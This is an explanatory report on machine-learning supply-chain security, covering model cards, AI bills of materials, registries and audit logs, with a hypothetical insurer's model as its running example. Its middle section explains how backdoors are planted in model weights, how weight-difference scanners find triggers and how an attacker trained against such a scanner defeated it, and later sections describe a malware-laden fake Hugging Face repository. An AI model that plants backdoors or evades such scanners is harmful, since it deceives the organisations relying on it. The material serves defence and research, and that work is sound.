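# Model cards, model lifecycle management and audit logs as security controls for machine-learning supply chains

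## How a machine-learning model is supplied, and where it can be altered

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes mainly from training. During training, an algorithm adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the program does well on a large body of examples. Training a large model from scratch costs more than most organisations can afford, so many adapt one that someone else trained. A model's supply chain consists of the people, data, software and services between its first training run and its daily use.

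An attacker can alter or replace the model at almost any point along that chain before it reaches the organisation that relies on it. The defences are largely records: publishers' descriptions of their models, lists of components, cryptographic checks on files, catalogues of approved versions, and logs of who changed what. A record justifies trust only if its author was honest and well informed, an attacker cannot rewrite it, and somebody looks at it, preferably before the model runs.

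Organisations may know little about their own supply chains. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), by Plexal and the Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre, reports a survey of 18 people from 13 organisations before a workshop, in which 78 per cent reported limited or partial visibility of the supply chain behind their AI. The sample is tiny, but people who attend a workshop on the subject are probably better informed than most.

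### From training data to a served model

A hypothetical insurer wants a language model to read claims letters. It cannot train one from scratch, so it starts with a base model, a general-purpose model that others can adapt.

A company the insurer has never dealt with gathers training data and writes training code, which uses open-source libraries such as PyTorch, a widely used framework for building models. Training produces the weights. The company packages them with a configuration file, which gives the model's dimensions, and a tokenizer, which cuts text into the small units (tokens) that the model processes. It also adds templates that arrange a user's words in the form the model expects, and sometimes code. Together, these files are the model artifact.

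An attacker can tamper with a model package without changing the weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attacker who pairs a benign model with a modified wrapper (the code around the model) and modified metadata, then re-uploads the bundle as though it were the official release. According to the same paper, defences that check file integrity rarely cover templates and configuration.

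The company publishes its artifact on a model hub, a public site where people publish and download models. Hugging Face, the largest hub, hosts more than two million models. Anyone can download the weights of the company's model, so it is called an open-weight model. A data scientist at the insurer downloads the model and fine-tunes it, which means she briefly continues its training on the insurer's own claims letters. This changes the weights and produces a new artifact that inherits most of the base model's properties, good or bad.

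She stores the result as version 7 in the insurer's model registry, a catalogue of its model versions and their release status. After approval, the serving system (the software that loads a model and passes requests to it) fetches version 7. The model then drafts a summary of each incoming letter and recommends either payment or a closer look by a claims handler. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025), in joint guidance with the American NSA, the British NCSC and other agencies, advises organisations to keep a registry of versions they have verified, tested and approved, and to test each new version before use.

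Ordinary software reaches its users by similar steps. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025), a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, compares the two. Training code corresponds to source code, and training data to some of the dependencies, the outside components that a program needs. The training run corresponds to the build, which turns source code into a finished program, and the trained model corresponds to that program. Much of what security engineers know about attacks on software therefore applies to models too. An attacker can submit an unauthorised change, interfere with the build, upload a modified package or break into the site that distributes it. Researchers had already found 1,681 leaked Hugging Face access tokens, which could have let strangers upload models under other people's names.

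Meiklejohn and colleagues also describe the opposing view they find most reasonable, which is that open models have more urgent problems, the tools are too unstable for anyone to settle on protections yet, and an effective protection would cost too much. They answer the concern about cost with a working tool for signing models, and the concern about unstable tools by proposing that hubs adopt it before training frameworks do. On urgency, they point to attacks that have already happened. These attacks show that the danger is real, but how it ranks against the other problems of open models remains a matter of judgement.

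### Five ways in

An attacker who wants the insurer to run a bad model has at least these options:

- An attacker publishes a lookalike repository under a name close to that of a well-known publisher or model, and waits for people to download from it.
- An attacker hides code in a model file, and the code runs on the user's machine when the user loads the file.
- An attacker alters the weights, by further training or by editing the numbers directly, so that the model misbehaves.
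- An attacker compromises a software dependency or the training job, so that the publisher's own process turns out a bad model.
- Someone with access to the user's own registry swaps the approved files for others, and the serving system loads the substitute.

Loading a model file can run code. This usually happens with pickle, a Python format whose files contain instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, because an attacker can add other instructions to the file. Formats that hold only numbers prevent this, but they don't stop an attacker from changing the numbers themselves. The Australian Signals Directorate says these formats rarely have significant downsides.

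A compromised dependency can also target the model rather than the host computer. *Supply-Chain Attacks in Machine Learning Frameworks* (Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz, 2025) presents a class of attacks that use ordinary weaknesses in open-source packages to inject innocuous-looking Python code aimed at machine-learning models. A virus scanner that checks for password theft or strange network traffic could easily miss such code.

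Substituting a model inside the registry requires a different kind of attacker. Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, distinguish the supply-chain adversary, who can tamper with artifacts, tokenizers and packages, from the insider, who has privileged access to model versions, logs or deployment settings. An outsider who steals an employee's password gains much the same access as an insider. If the insurer checks its model only on the day of download, however carefully, it will not detect a substitution this attacker makes later.

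A tampered model here means one whose artifact somebody altered or replaced without authorisation from the people responsible for it. This excludes a model in which the publisher itself planted something, which checks for unauthorised changes cannot catch because the publisher authorised every change.

### What the weights do and do not reveal

The insurer has the whole artifact on its own disks, so it could examine the model directly instead of relying on the paperwork. This is often sensible for code. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) divides a language model into weights and the code that runs them, and treats code tampering as a familiar problem for which malware scanners are the first line of defence. The weights are harder to check because they can contain backdoors.

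A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model that appears only on inputs the attacker has chosen. Suppose the insurer's base model contains one that survives fine-tuning and makes the model recommend payment whenever a letter includes a certain odd phrase. The model handles all other letters well, so the insurer's accuracy tests don't reveal the problem. If a programmer had written the same rule into ordinary source code, a reviewer could find the line that compares the letter with the phrase, even if it was disguised. A model has no such line, because the rule lies in the combined effect of many weights, which are numbers without individual meanings. In a post on its security blog, Google compares the task to reverse engineering an executable to identify malware, and concludes that inspection cannot settle whether someone injected bad behaviour.

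*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) qualifies that conclusion slightly, with a method that recovers trigger phrases from small fine-tuned models without running them. The method subtracts the weights of a trusted base model from those of the suspect model, ΔW = W − W_ref, and measures how strongly the difference in the early layers acts on each token in the vocabulary. The raw scores are nearly useless, because fine-tuning tends to amplify the same directions whatever the model is trained to do. The rankings from two unrelated clean fine-tunes, for example, correlated at 0.78. So the method also scores several clean fine-tunes of the same base, and expresses each token's score as the number of standard deviations above the clean average. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the top candidate among 49,152 tokens was "ledger". The method identified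 a true trigger token for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models.

Khilar then showed that an attacker who knew the detection method could evade it. Adding the detection score to the training objective as a penalty reduced recovery to zero, while the backdoor still worked every time and accuracy on normal inputs did not change. The exact figures deserve little weight, because the task was synthetic and Khilar tested only two models at each penalty strength.

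The method is also limited because it needs a base model that the auditor already trusts. Comparing version 7 with the downloaded base shows only what fine-tuning changed, so it misses any backdoor that was already in the base. To get a trustworthy reference, the insurer needs records of where the base came from.

Scanners that work without a reference have trouble clearing clean models. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, ran one on 22 model artifacts. It classified four of the five backdoored models correctly but labelled the fifth "suspicious", along with all 17 clean models. Microsoft reports better results, with a low rate of false alarms, for a scanner that gets a model to repeat fragments of the data used to poison it. The company tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters (weights). The scanner works best on triggers that produce one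 fixed response, and Microsoft recommends using it as one component among several. How much a model leaks also seems to vary with the backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports that, of 512 unprompted texts sampled from a model with a planted obsession with Harry Potter, exactly one was related to Harry Potter. That experiment tested the premise of Microsoft's scanner, that models leak what they have memorised, but not its full procedure.

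Theoretical results are mixed on whether better tools could close the gap. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that, for certain learning algorithms and under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can plant a backdoor that stays undetectable even to someone with the full weights and training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a more hopeful result for defenders when attackers work only through the labels of poisoned training examples. Such an attacker relies on training to teach the model the rule that separates triggers from ordinary inputs, so the rule must be learnable from examples. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can therefore run the same training procedure and recover the rule.

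The proof does not cover an attacker who edits the weights directly. It also assumes that some triggers are already known, but the insurer knows of none until something has gone wrong. So a scan can currently give good grounds for rejecting a model, but much weaker grounds for accepting one.

### Three questions for the records

The insurer cannot learn everything it needs from the weights, so it has to establish from the model's history where the model came from, whether it is still the same, and who is affected if it is bad.

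The five points of attack show why a model's origin and the sameness of its files need separate checks. If the data scientist downloads from a lookalike repository, the files may stay identical from the impostor's upload to the insurer's servers, so only a check on their origin exposes the fraud. If an employee swaps the files of version 7, the registry still correctly records where the original files came from, so only a comparison of the files themselves catches the swap. If an attacker corrupted the publisher's training job, both checks pass, because the publisher vouches for the model in good faith and the files are unchanged since release. A record of how the training ran, including the code and data used, might reveal the fault. Meiklejohn and colleagues acknowledge that the model signatures they propose carry no information about what a model does or how it was produced.

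Finding out who a bad model affects means tracing the chain in the other direction, from the model to everything people built on it. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, traced 16,977 Hugging Face models that a public security database had flagged as unsafe. They found 3,757 of them, or 22 per cent, in the code of at least one open-source project. They also found 419 fine-tuned derivatives, 185 software packages and more than 1,200 deployed applications. One flagged model, a text-sentiment classifier with about 655,000 downloads, appeared in 449 code repositories. Another 24 models were derived from it, and 82 public applications used it.

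A scanner's flag does not prove an attack, and a model's name in source code does not show that anyone loaded it. In other respects the count is surely too low. Nguyen and colleagues found derivatives through a tag in which publishers declare their base model, so they missed any whose publisher left the tag out. They also could not see private systems such as the insurer's version 7. If the base model turned out to be bad, nobody outside could warn the insurer specifically, and the insurer could connect a general warning to version 7 only if it had recorded which base model it used.

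The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) quotes Mihai Maruseac, a Google engineer, as saying that tamperproof and verifiable records would let people "inspect the ML supply chain immediately in case of incidents", whereas without them the insurer would have to ask other people for the information.

### Preventing, detecting and correcting

A control is a measure that prevents an attack, detects it or limits its damage. Natanzi and Tang use the customary terms preventive, detective, corrective and compensating controls. A compensating control replaces the proper measure where that measure is impractical. At the insurer, a rule that nobody can approve their own model for release is preventive. A nightly check that the files on the serving system match those approved as version 7 is detective. Going back to version 6 and retraining from a sound base is corrective, and it requires somebody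 to have kept version 6 and a note of how to rebuild version 7.

Which label applies depends on how a tool is used. The nightly check becomes a preventive control if the serving system uses the same data to compare the files before loading them and rejects any that differ. Most records prevent nothing on their own. A log entry showing that someone replaced version 7 at two in the morning is useful only if a person or a program reads it and can act on it.

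Sources differ somewhat on whether to emphasise prevention or detection. Meiklejohn and colleagues consider it difficult, if not impossible, to prevent attacks on model integrity by technical means, because so many of them rely on deception or on malware, which nobody has managed to eliminate. They prefer detection modelled on Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites. The logs let a site's owner see that an authority has issued a false certificate, although they do not prevent it. The Australian Signals Directorate considers prevention often more effective for training data. For models, it advises checks when they are retrieved, followed by continuous monitoring.

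Whether the insurer can prevent an attack or only detect it depends on who controls the place where the model is stored. The insurer cannot stop a stranger from uploading a lookalike model to a public hub, so it has to notice the lookalike when downloading. In its own registry, it decides who may write to version 7, so it can start preventing attacks there by setting permissions.

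## Model cards: what a publisher claims about a model

When the insurer's data scientist opens a model's page on a hub, she usually sees its model card first. A model card is the publisher's description of a model's origin, intended use, evaluation and limits. Model cards were invented for a purpose other than checking whether a model is safe to download, though they look like a natural place to check.

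Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed that publishers release every model with a record of one or two pages. Their concern was fairness. Researchers had shown that commercial face-recognition systems made disproportionately many errors on darker-skinned women, and this came to light only after the systems were in use. Customers choosing a model had almost no documentation to warn them. The proposed card has nine sections:

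- Model details: who developed the model and when, its version, type and licence, and where to send questions.
- Intended use: the uses and users that the developer had in mind, and the uses that are out of scope.
- Factors: the groups of people, instruments and conditions across which performance may vary.
- Metrics: how the developer measures performance, and why in that way.
- Evaluation data: which datasets the developer tested the model on, and why.
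- Training data: the same for training, or a bare minimum where the data are proprietary.
- Quantitative analyses: results for each factor, and for combinations such as age and sex together.
- Ethical considerations: sensitive data, foreseeable harms and what the developer did about them.
- Caveats and recommendations: anything else a user should know.

One of their two worked examples is a card for a program that scores online comments for toxicity. It compares version 1, which did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", with version 5, whose performance was much more even. Someone running a forum could use the card to decide which version to install, but not to find out whether somebody had altered the files in transit, and the authors did not design it for that. They warned that a card's accuracy "relies on the integrity of the creator(s)", and doubted that any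 standard format could soon prevent misleading cards, deliberate or not.

### The card on a Hugging Face page

On Hugging Face, the card is a text file called README.md in the same repository (the folder of files behind a model's page) as the weights. Most of it is free text, but the publisher can add a block of metadata at the top, between two lines of three dashes. The block is written in YAML, a simple format for labelled values. The examples in Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* include the language, the licence, the datasets, some tags and the base model. Hugging Face uses this block to sort and filter models. If the insurer published its version 7, the data scientist would enter the name of the company's repository under "base_model". Cards are optional, according to Hugging Face's *LLM Course documentation*, so she could also publish the model without one.

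Several of these fields are of some use to a security reviewer:

| Field | How it helps | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Developer and contact address | Gives the reviewer someone to ask or warn | An impostor can copy both |
| Version and date | Help match a public warning to a release | The publisher types them in, and nothing ties them to the files |
| Base model | Helps trace faults that a model inherited | Names a repository, but not a particular version of its files |
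| Datasets | Help trace poisoned training data | Publishers often leave them out or use the field loosely |
| Intended use and limits | Help a reviewer notice odd behaviour | Cover only what the publisher knows and discloses |

The base model field matters most when something goes wrong with a model. Nguyen and colleagues used this tag to find derivatives of flagged models.

An honest entry in a model card's datasets field can mislead. In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that finds personal information in text so that other software can mask it. In a request titled *Add data attribution section for AI transparency*, the makers of the PII-Masking-300k benchmark noted that the model's Hugging Face card listed no datasets, and asked OpenAI to add their benchmark because OpenAI had used it for evaluation. But a release checklist in Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*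 describes the field as a list of training datasets. In a longer card published as a PDF, OpenAI (2026) explains that it tested on the benchmark's held-out examples and did not train on the rest. If OpenAI had agreed to the request, a reviewer looking for models trained on that dataset would have picked out Privacy Filter by mistake.

A reviewer would also want a digest of each file (a short fingerprint that changes if any byte of the file changes), the identity of whoever signed the files, and an address for reporting security faults in confidence. Neither the original nine sections nor Hugging Face's sample metadata provides for any of these. Even ordinary contact details are often missing. Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023) found them in fewer than half of the 132 model documents they rated for *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*. Some publishers keep security information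 elsewhere in the repository. OpenAI's *privacy-filter* repository, for example, includes a separate signature file, model.sig.

### From a good card to a trusted model

A detailed card seems to attract users. For *What's documented in AI?* (2024), Liang, Rajani and colleagues wrote new cards of about 600 words for 42 popular models that had no card or a very short one. They measured the change in average weekly downloads between the three weeks before and the three weeks after, then subtracted the change over the same weeks for 92 similar models whose cards they left alone. Downloads of the models with new cards rose moderately relative to the others. The rise may not reflect trust, since a good card also helps people find a model and get it running.

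Still, it is tempting to reason that a model has a good card and can therefore be trusted. This argument needs at least three premises:

- The card is true.
- The card describes the exact files that the reader is about to download.
- The reader can act on what the card contains.

Some claims in a model card are easier to check than others. The data scientist can test the stated accuracy by running the model on her own claims letters, and OpenAI recommends that users run this kind of test before deploying Privacy Filter. She has no similar test for who trained the model or on what data, so she relies on the card's author, who may not be the developer. Bhat and colleagues found at least four cards that Hugging Face staff had written on behalf of a model's creators.

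An honest publisher may also be wrong. A publisher who doesn't know that an attacker has corrupted the training job will report good test results, and nothing in the card will reveal the backdoor.

### A genuine card on the wrong files

Nothing on Hugging Face binds a model card to the weights beside it, because they are separate files and a publisher can change one without the other. The latest change in OpenAI's repository harmlessly added sample code to README.md and left the weights alone. If someone replaced the weights and left the card alone, the page would look the same as before. Cards also go out of date through neglect. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) observe in *AI Transparency Atlas* that publishers rarely update documentation when they make major changes to a model.

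An impostor can go further and attach a genuine card to entirely different files. This happened to Privacy Filter within weeks of its release. *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), a report by the security company HiddenLayer, describes a repository whose card copied OpenAI's almost word for word, including the link to OpenAI's PDF. The attacker's only change was to add an instruction to download the repository and run a script, either start.bat or loader.py.

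The loader began with decoy code that printed fake training output. It then called a function whose name suggested that it verified checksums, which are used to test whether files are intact. The function instead fetched a command from a public website and ran it in a hidden window. On Windows, after several more steps, this installed a program that stole browser passwords, session cookies, cryptocurrency wallets and Discord data. On Linux and macOS, the command failed silently. The Hacker News (2026) points out that keeping the command on an outside website let the attackers switch to different malware without modifying the repository.

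The repository reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated". Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names that fit one of two patterns that looked automatically generated. The download count is therefore a poor guide to how many people ran the script. HiddenLayer also found six repositories with a nearly identical loader under another account. Several were named after well-known models such as DeepSeek and Qwen. Hugging Face removed the fake Privacy Filter after HiddenLayer reported it.

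Apart from the added instruction, the card's text was about as accurate as it was on OpenAI's own page. It described OpenAI's model, but the loader in the repository was the attacker's. A reviewer grading the card for completeness would have scored it about the same as the original. The link to OpenAI's PDF was not evidence that OpenAI had published the repository, because anyone can link to a public document. A link from OpenAI's website to the repository would have been evidence, since an outsider cannot normally add one.

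A hub cannot assume that a copied card is a sign of fraud, because honest users copy cards too. Another account on Hugging Face has re-uploaded Privacy Filter with OpenAI's card text, apparently without malice. The sample code in that copy still refers to OpenAI's repository, so a user who runs it will load OpenAI's files instead of the re-uploaded ones.

The fake page's address gave the publisher's name as "Open-OSS" instead of "openai", and its card included instructions to run a script, whereas OpenAI's sample code loads the model through a standard library. A careful visitor could have noticed these clues, but only if she knew what the genuine address and card looked like.

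### What publishers fill in

Even an accurate model card attached to the right files is of little use if it omits information readers need or puts it where they can't find it. Researchers have measured these problems mostly by counting which topics cards cover.

The largest count of model cards, by Liang and colleagues, covered all 74,970 model repositories that they found on Hugging Face in October 2022. Of these, 32,111 had a card, which is about 43 per cent (the paper gives 44.2). Models with cards accounted for 90.5 per cent of downloads. The researchers searched the cards for keywords belonging to each section and found a training section in 74.3 per cent, but a limitations section in only 17.4 per cent and an evaluation section in 15.4 per cent. Among the 100 most downloaded models, the figures were 39 per cent for limitations and 47 per cent for evaluation.

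In 2025 Mamirov and colleagues checked whether 100 Hugging Face cards covered each of 11 topics in detail, only mentioned it or left it out. More than 90 per cent at least mentioned the model's architecture, its evaluation metrics and the computing power it needs. Roughly 65 per cent mentioned safety evaluation and 60 per cent mentioned out-of-scope uses, often with little detail. These figures are far higher than those from 2022, but the difference may not all reflect better cards, because a sample of 100 can easily lean towards better-known models and a person can recognise a topic that a keyword search for section headings would miss.

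The same cards were hard to compare because they used 947 different section names, including 97 for information about how to use the model and eight for the licence. To extract the same facts from every card automatically, an organisation would first have to work out which headings meant the same thing. Some cards also give too little information to be useful. Bhat and colleagues mention one that describes its model as a "Dutch pre-trained BERT model" (BERT is an older type of language model) without specifying what kind of Dutch text it suits. They contrast it with Nvidia's card for a model that detects people in images, which warns of errors when a target is smaller than 10 by 10 pixels or more than 20 per cent hidden.

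These counts did not focus on security. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) came closer by checking ten model cards against 43 ethical requirements, drawn mostly from 26 published guidelines on AI. Five were cards that earlier studies had praised, and five belonged to models that were trending on Hugging Face in early 2025. All ten explained the quality of the training or evaluation, and six contained some assessment of risk. None, including the five praised cards, explained any security measures against outside threats, although guidelines from every source the researchers searched include this requirement. Ten cards are too few to estimate how common this omission is.

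Documentation can also score highly for completeness and still have this gap. Mamirov and colleagues built a scoring system and applied it to 50 models. Three language models read the documentation a search finds and vote on how fully it covers each topic. The large developers scored about 80 per cent, and most others scored below 60. The system gives 45 of its 100 points to safety evaluation and critical risks, such as help with making weapons. It gives one point for the developer's name, two for the version and one for the model's dependencies. It gives none for digests or signatures, so a publisher could get full marks without giving readers any way to check the files.

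### Getting authors to write better cards

Bhat and colleagues surveyed 132 documents and found that 18 of 22 kinds of information appeared in fewer than half of them. Hugging Face's practice of labelling every README a "model card" seemed to achieve little, because those documents contained about as much information as GitHub READMEs that never mentioned model cards. The researchers concluded that authors need support while they are still developing the model, so they built a tool called DocML and tested whether a reminder at the right moment helps.

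DocML works inside JupyterLab, a program where data scientists write and run code in documents called notebooks. It shows the sections of a model card next to the code, with a short explanation of each section and links to good examples. It also links sections to the code they describe, and warns the author about empty sections when she exports the card.

Sixteen people took part in the experiment, eight with DocML and eight without. Each received a notebook and an incomplete card, and had about 20 minutes for each of two tasks, which involved choosing or changing a model and updating its card. Three of the eight people with DocML added something about ethics, such as the model's use of race as an input, and none of those without it did. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because even if the tool made no difference, three such people would all end up in the same group about one time in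 five. Bhat and colleagues also acknowledge that the effect of a reminder is hard to measure because everyone had just heard about the model card proposal.

The experiment also tested accuracy, which matters more for security. The researchers had planted three errors in the card that contradicted the notebook. The eight people with DocML corrected 9 of a possible 24, and the eight without it corrected 10. The tool may have led people to cover more topics, but it did not make the cards more accurate, even though the participants had the code. Someone who downloads a finished model often has no training code to compare the card with.

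Another approach is to let software write parts of the card. Of the cards that Liang and colleagues collected, 639 had a section on environmental impact, and about 85 per cent of those sections were standard text inserted by two model-building tools. Appel (2025), in *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security*, warns that automatic documentation often introduces errors, though she prefers it to no documentation. The risk probably depends on which field of the card the software fills in, because a program can compute a digest exactly from the files, but describing a model's limits takes judgement.

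### Adding a security section

Appel's own proposal is to give the model card a tenth section, on security, with five parts:

- Risk analysis: how attractive the model is to attackers, how sensitive its data are, and how many people have access to it.
- Training and evaluation data: where the data came from, and whether the developer cleaned them of malicious examples.
- Model security: whether the developer inspected the model for tampering or took steps to remove it, and whether the model carries a watermark that identifies it.
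- Protection against theft: limits on the number of queries, checks on user behaviour, and conventional measures such as logins.
- Security testing: whether anyone has tried to attack the model, and with what result.

These entries would give the insurer's reviewer some sensible questions to ask a publisher. A publisher who has to fill in "security testing" may also realise that nobody has done any, and raising developers' awareness is a large part of Appel's aim. The section would do less to protect the files in transit. Only the watermark helps a reader confirm that she has the publisher's model, and the section has no field for a digest or a signer.

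Appel raises objections to her own proposal. Details of a model's defences may help attackers, especially when the card is public. The person writing the card may not have the information, so entries could be incomplete or even false. Publishers who ignore the existing nine sections will probably ignore a tenth. She suggests an experiment in which an organisation requires the new section from only some of its staff. Testers would then attack all the systems and compare how often they succeed between the two groups. This would be a much better test than counting filled-in sections, because it would measure whether the documentation makes systems safer.

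A more basic objection is that a fuller card is still an unverified claim. If OpenAI's card had contained a security section, the impostor could have copied that too, making the fake page look even more reassuring. Mitchell and colleagues recommended combining cards with outside audits and adversarial testing. More detailed cards are worth having where the publisher's identity is certain, because an auditor can hold the publisher to a specific statement, such as the date and result of a security test.

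Adding digests to the card would not expose impostors either. A digest there would reveal accidental damage, or tampering by an attacker who could alter the weights but not the README. The people behind the fake Privacy Filter controlled the whole repository, so they could have published digests of their own files in the card, and every file would have matched. To detect the switch, a user would have needed digests obtained from OpenAI by another route.

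## AI bills of materials: a machine-readable list of components

An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) is a machine-readable list of components. The insurer runs version 7, a few dozen other models and all the libraries they need. When somebody publishes a warning about one of these, the insurer can use a program to search the AIBOM instead of checking every model card.

Software companies already use a software bill of materials (SBOM), a nested inventory of the components in a program. In 2023 CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, reasoned that because AI is software, SBOMs should also cover AI models and their dependencies, including data. *Driving AI Transparency* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, cites that statement as early official support for AI bills of materials (AIBOMs).

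An AIBOM overlaps with a model card and with provenance, but each records different information. The model card for version 7 would explain in prose that the model summarises claims letters and does badly on some of them, such as letters about boats. The AIBOM would list the weights file, the base model, the set of claims letters and PyTorch. The provenance would record who ran the training, when, with which code and in what order. An AIBOM can include some of the information from both, since the main formats have room for model card entries and a model's ancestors, but a list of components doesn't show how someone combined them.

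### An entry for version 7

Two standard formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, have fields for AI. CycloneDX comes from OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, and its version 1.7 is also a formal standard, Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (2025). A shortened entry for the insurer's model, broadly following the examples in OWASP's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM*, might look like this:

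```json
{
  "bomFormat": "CycloneDX",
  "specVersion": "1.7",
  "version": 1,
  "metadata": {
    "component": {
      "type": "machine-learning-model",
      "bom-ref": "claims-reader-7",
      "name": "claims-reader",
      "version": "7",
      "components": [{
        "type": "data",
        "name": "model.safetensors",
        "hashes": [{ "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "9f2c..." }]
      }],
      "pedigree": {
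        "ancestors": [{
          "type": "machine-learning-model",
          "name": "base-company/base-model",
          "purl": "pkg:huggingface/base-company/base-model@4e1d..."
        }]
      },
      "modelCard": {
        "modelParameters": {
          "datasets": [{
            "type": "dataset",
            "name": "Claims letters",
            "classification": "private"
          }]
        }
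      }
    }
  },
  "components": [
    { "type": "library", "bom-ref": "torch", "name": "torch", "version": "2.9.0" }
  ],
  "dependencies": [
    { "ref": "claims-reader-7", "dependsOn": ["torch"] }
  ]
}
```

The first three lines describe the list itself. The component under "metadata" is the model that the list describes. It contains the weights file and its digest, which is shortened here. A full entry would list the configuration, tokenizer and templates in the same way. An author who has listed every file can mark the collection "complete", but readers have to trust the author on this.

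The "pedigree" block names the model that version 7 came from. The string beginning "pkg:" is a package URL, a standard format for a component's location: the hub, the account, the repository and, after the @ sign, the exact revision. Including the revision makes this more precise than Hugging Face's base model tag, which names only a repository. However, authors can omit the revision, and OWASP's own example of a pedigree gives none for the parent, a Llama model from Meta.

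The insurer has described its dataset inside the model's entry. It could also list the dataset as a separate component, which OWASP prefers for most security purposes because a component can include the dataset's own history.

SPDX, a format from the Linux Foundation, stores the same facts in separate records. Its version 3.0 has an AI profile, in which a record called AIPackage describes the model, and a dataset profile, in which a DatasetPackage describes the data. Labelled relationships connect the records, for example to show that version 7 was "trainedOn" the claims letters and is a "descendantOf" the base model. The AI profile also has fields for limitations, energy use, safety risks and the use of sensitive personal information. Either format can help someone find a bad component, as long as somebody has filled it in.

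### What governments ask for

The most specific official guidance comes from the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), in which the cybersecurity agencies of seven countries worked with the European Commission. In May 2026 it published the minimum elements of an "SBOM for AI", its name for an AIBOM. The guidance is voluntary and comes to 50 elements in seven clusters:

| Cluster | Elements | Examples that bear on tampering |
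|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | Author of the list, author's signature, tool used |
| System | 9 | Components, data flow, version |
| Models | 13 | Producer, version, digest, description including lineage |
| Datasets | 10 | Digest, origin, datasets it derives from |
| Infrastructure | 2 | Libraries and frameworks, link to a hardware list |
| Security | 4 | Controls in place, link to known vulnerabilities |
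| Performance indicators | 2 | Resistance to manipulation |

This list goes well beyond a typical model card. It has a field for the digest of a model's files, and it distinguishes the model's producer from the list's author, who may be someone else. An author without access to the files should enter the digest as unknown. The parent model is less prominent and belongs under "model description", next to capabilities and limitations, although a general element for relationships also covers components derived from others.

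These elements add to those for ordinary software. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), co-written with 17 partner organisations, sets the baseline for software, including AI systems. It adds digests and licences for every component, and increases the number of fields from seven to 17, by the count in TechInformed's *SBOM guidance adds detail but no test for missing components*.

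### Scoring 97,940 lists

Such guidance assumes that somebody has the information. Generating AIBOMs for public models can show where it is missing. ALOHA, an early tool for this, copies metadata from Hugging Face model cards into the matching CycloneDX fields. Its developers tested it on 312 models and found incomplete metadata and cards that followed no common standard.

OWASP offers a similar tool, the AIBOM Generator. A user enters the name of a Hugging Face model, and the tool collects what it can from the repository, writes a CycloneDX file and scores the file for completeness. For *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (July 2026), Erfan, Ryan and Rahman started with 2,942,466 public models, kept those with more than 100 downloads, and used the tool to generate 97,940 AIBOMs. The mean score was 54.31 out of 100.

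The generator sorts the fields into five categories, each with a weight:

category score = (fields present ÷ fields in the category) × weight

final score = (sum of the five category scores) × penalty factor

Putting the study's mean for each category into the first formula gives:

| Category | Weight | Mean completeness | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 20 | 100% | 20.00 |
| Metadata | 20 | 40.00% | 8.00 |
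| Basic component information | 20 | 81.75% | 16.35 |
| Model card | 30 | 19.51% | 5.85 |
| External references | 10 | 68.02% | 6.80 |
| Sum before penalty | 100 | | 57.0 |

A file that lacks two or three "critical" fields loses 10 per cent of its points as a penalty, and one that lacks four or more loses 20 per cent. Lacking five or more "important" fields takes off another 5 per cent. Multiplying 57.0 by 0.95 gives 54.2, close to the reported mean, so most files probably received only the smallest penalty. Erfan and colleagues don't break the penalties down, but the lowest score in the study also fits. It is 46.6, which is 95 per cent of 49.1, the sum of the lowest completeness scores in each category.

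The required fields were complete in every file, but they are only the format's name and version, a serial number and the version of the list. All four describe the document, and the generator can write them without knowing anything about the model.

The description field was present in 99.99 per cent of files, but only 211 of the 97,940 (0.22 per cent) contained a meaningful description. The rest had placeholder text. Of the fields that depend on information from the publisher, a licence appeared in 73.14 per cent of files, datasets in 39.35 per cent (38,542 files), technical limitations in 16.74 per cent and a safety-risk assessment in 9.76 per cent. Models with one kind of documentation also tend to have others. Among models that cited a research paper, 64.93 per cent declared a dataset, against 35.35 per cent of the rest.

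Several fields, including intended use, ethical considerations and performance metrics, were empty in every file. The generator probably caused some of these gaps, because it either fails to extract this information from ordinary prose or doesn't search for it. Most of the cards that Mamirov and colleagues read mentioned out-of-scope uses, so at least some cards across the almost 98,000 models probably mentioned intended ones. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's extraction logic may influence which fields appear. The 19.51 per cent score for model cards therefore reflects both the cards and the tool, and it doesn't show how much each contributes.

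### A filled field and a true one

The generator's score measures whether a field is filled in, not whether its contents are true, and Erfan and colleagues warn against treating it as an assessment of a model's quality or safety.

One example in OWASP's guide records a score of 58.2 for Qwen-7B, a language model from Alibaba, on MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge. The entry gives the confidence interval as 94.28 to 95.72, which does not include the score. Somebody seems to have applied the margin of error to the confidence level of 95 per cent instead of the score. The entry would still pass a check for completeness because every field has a value.

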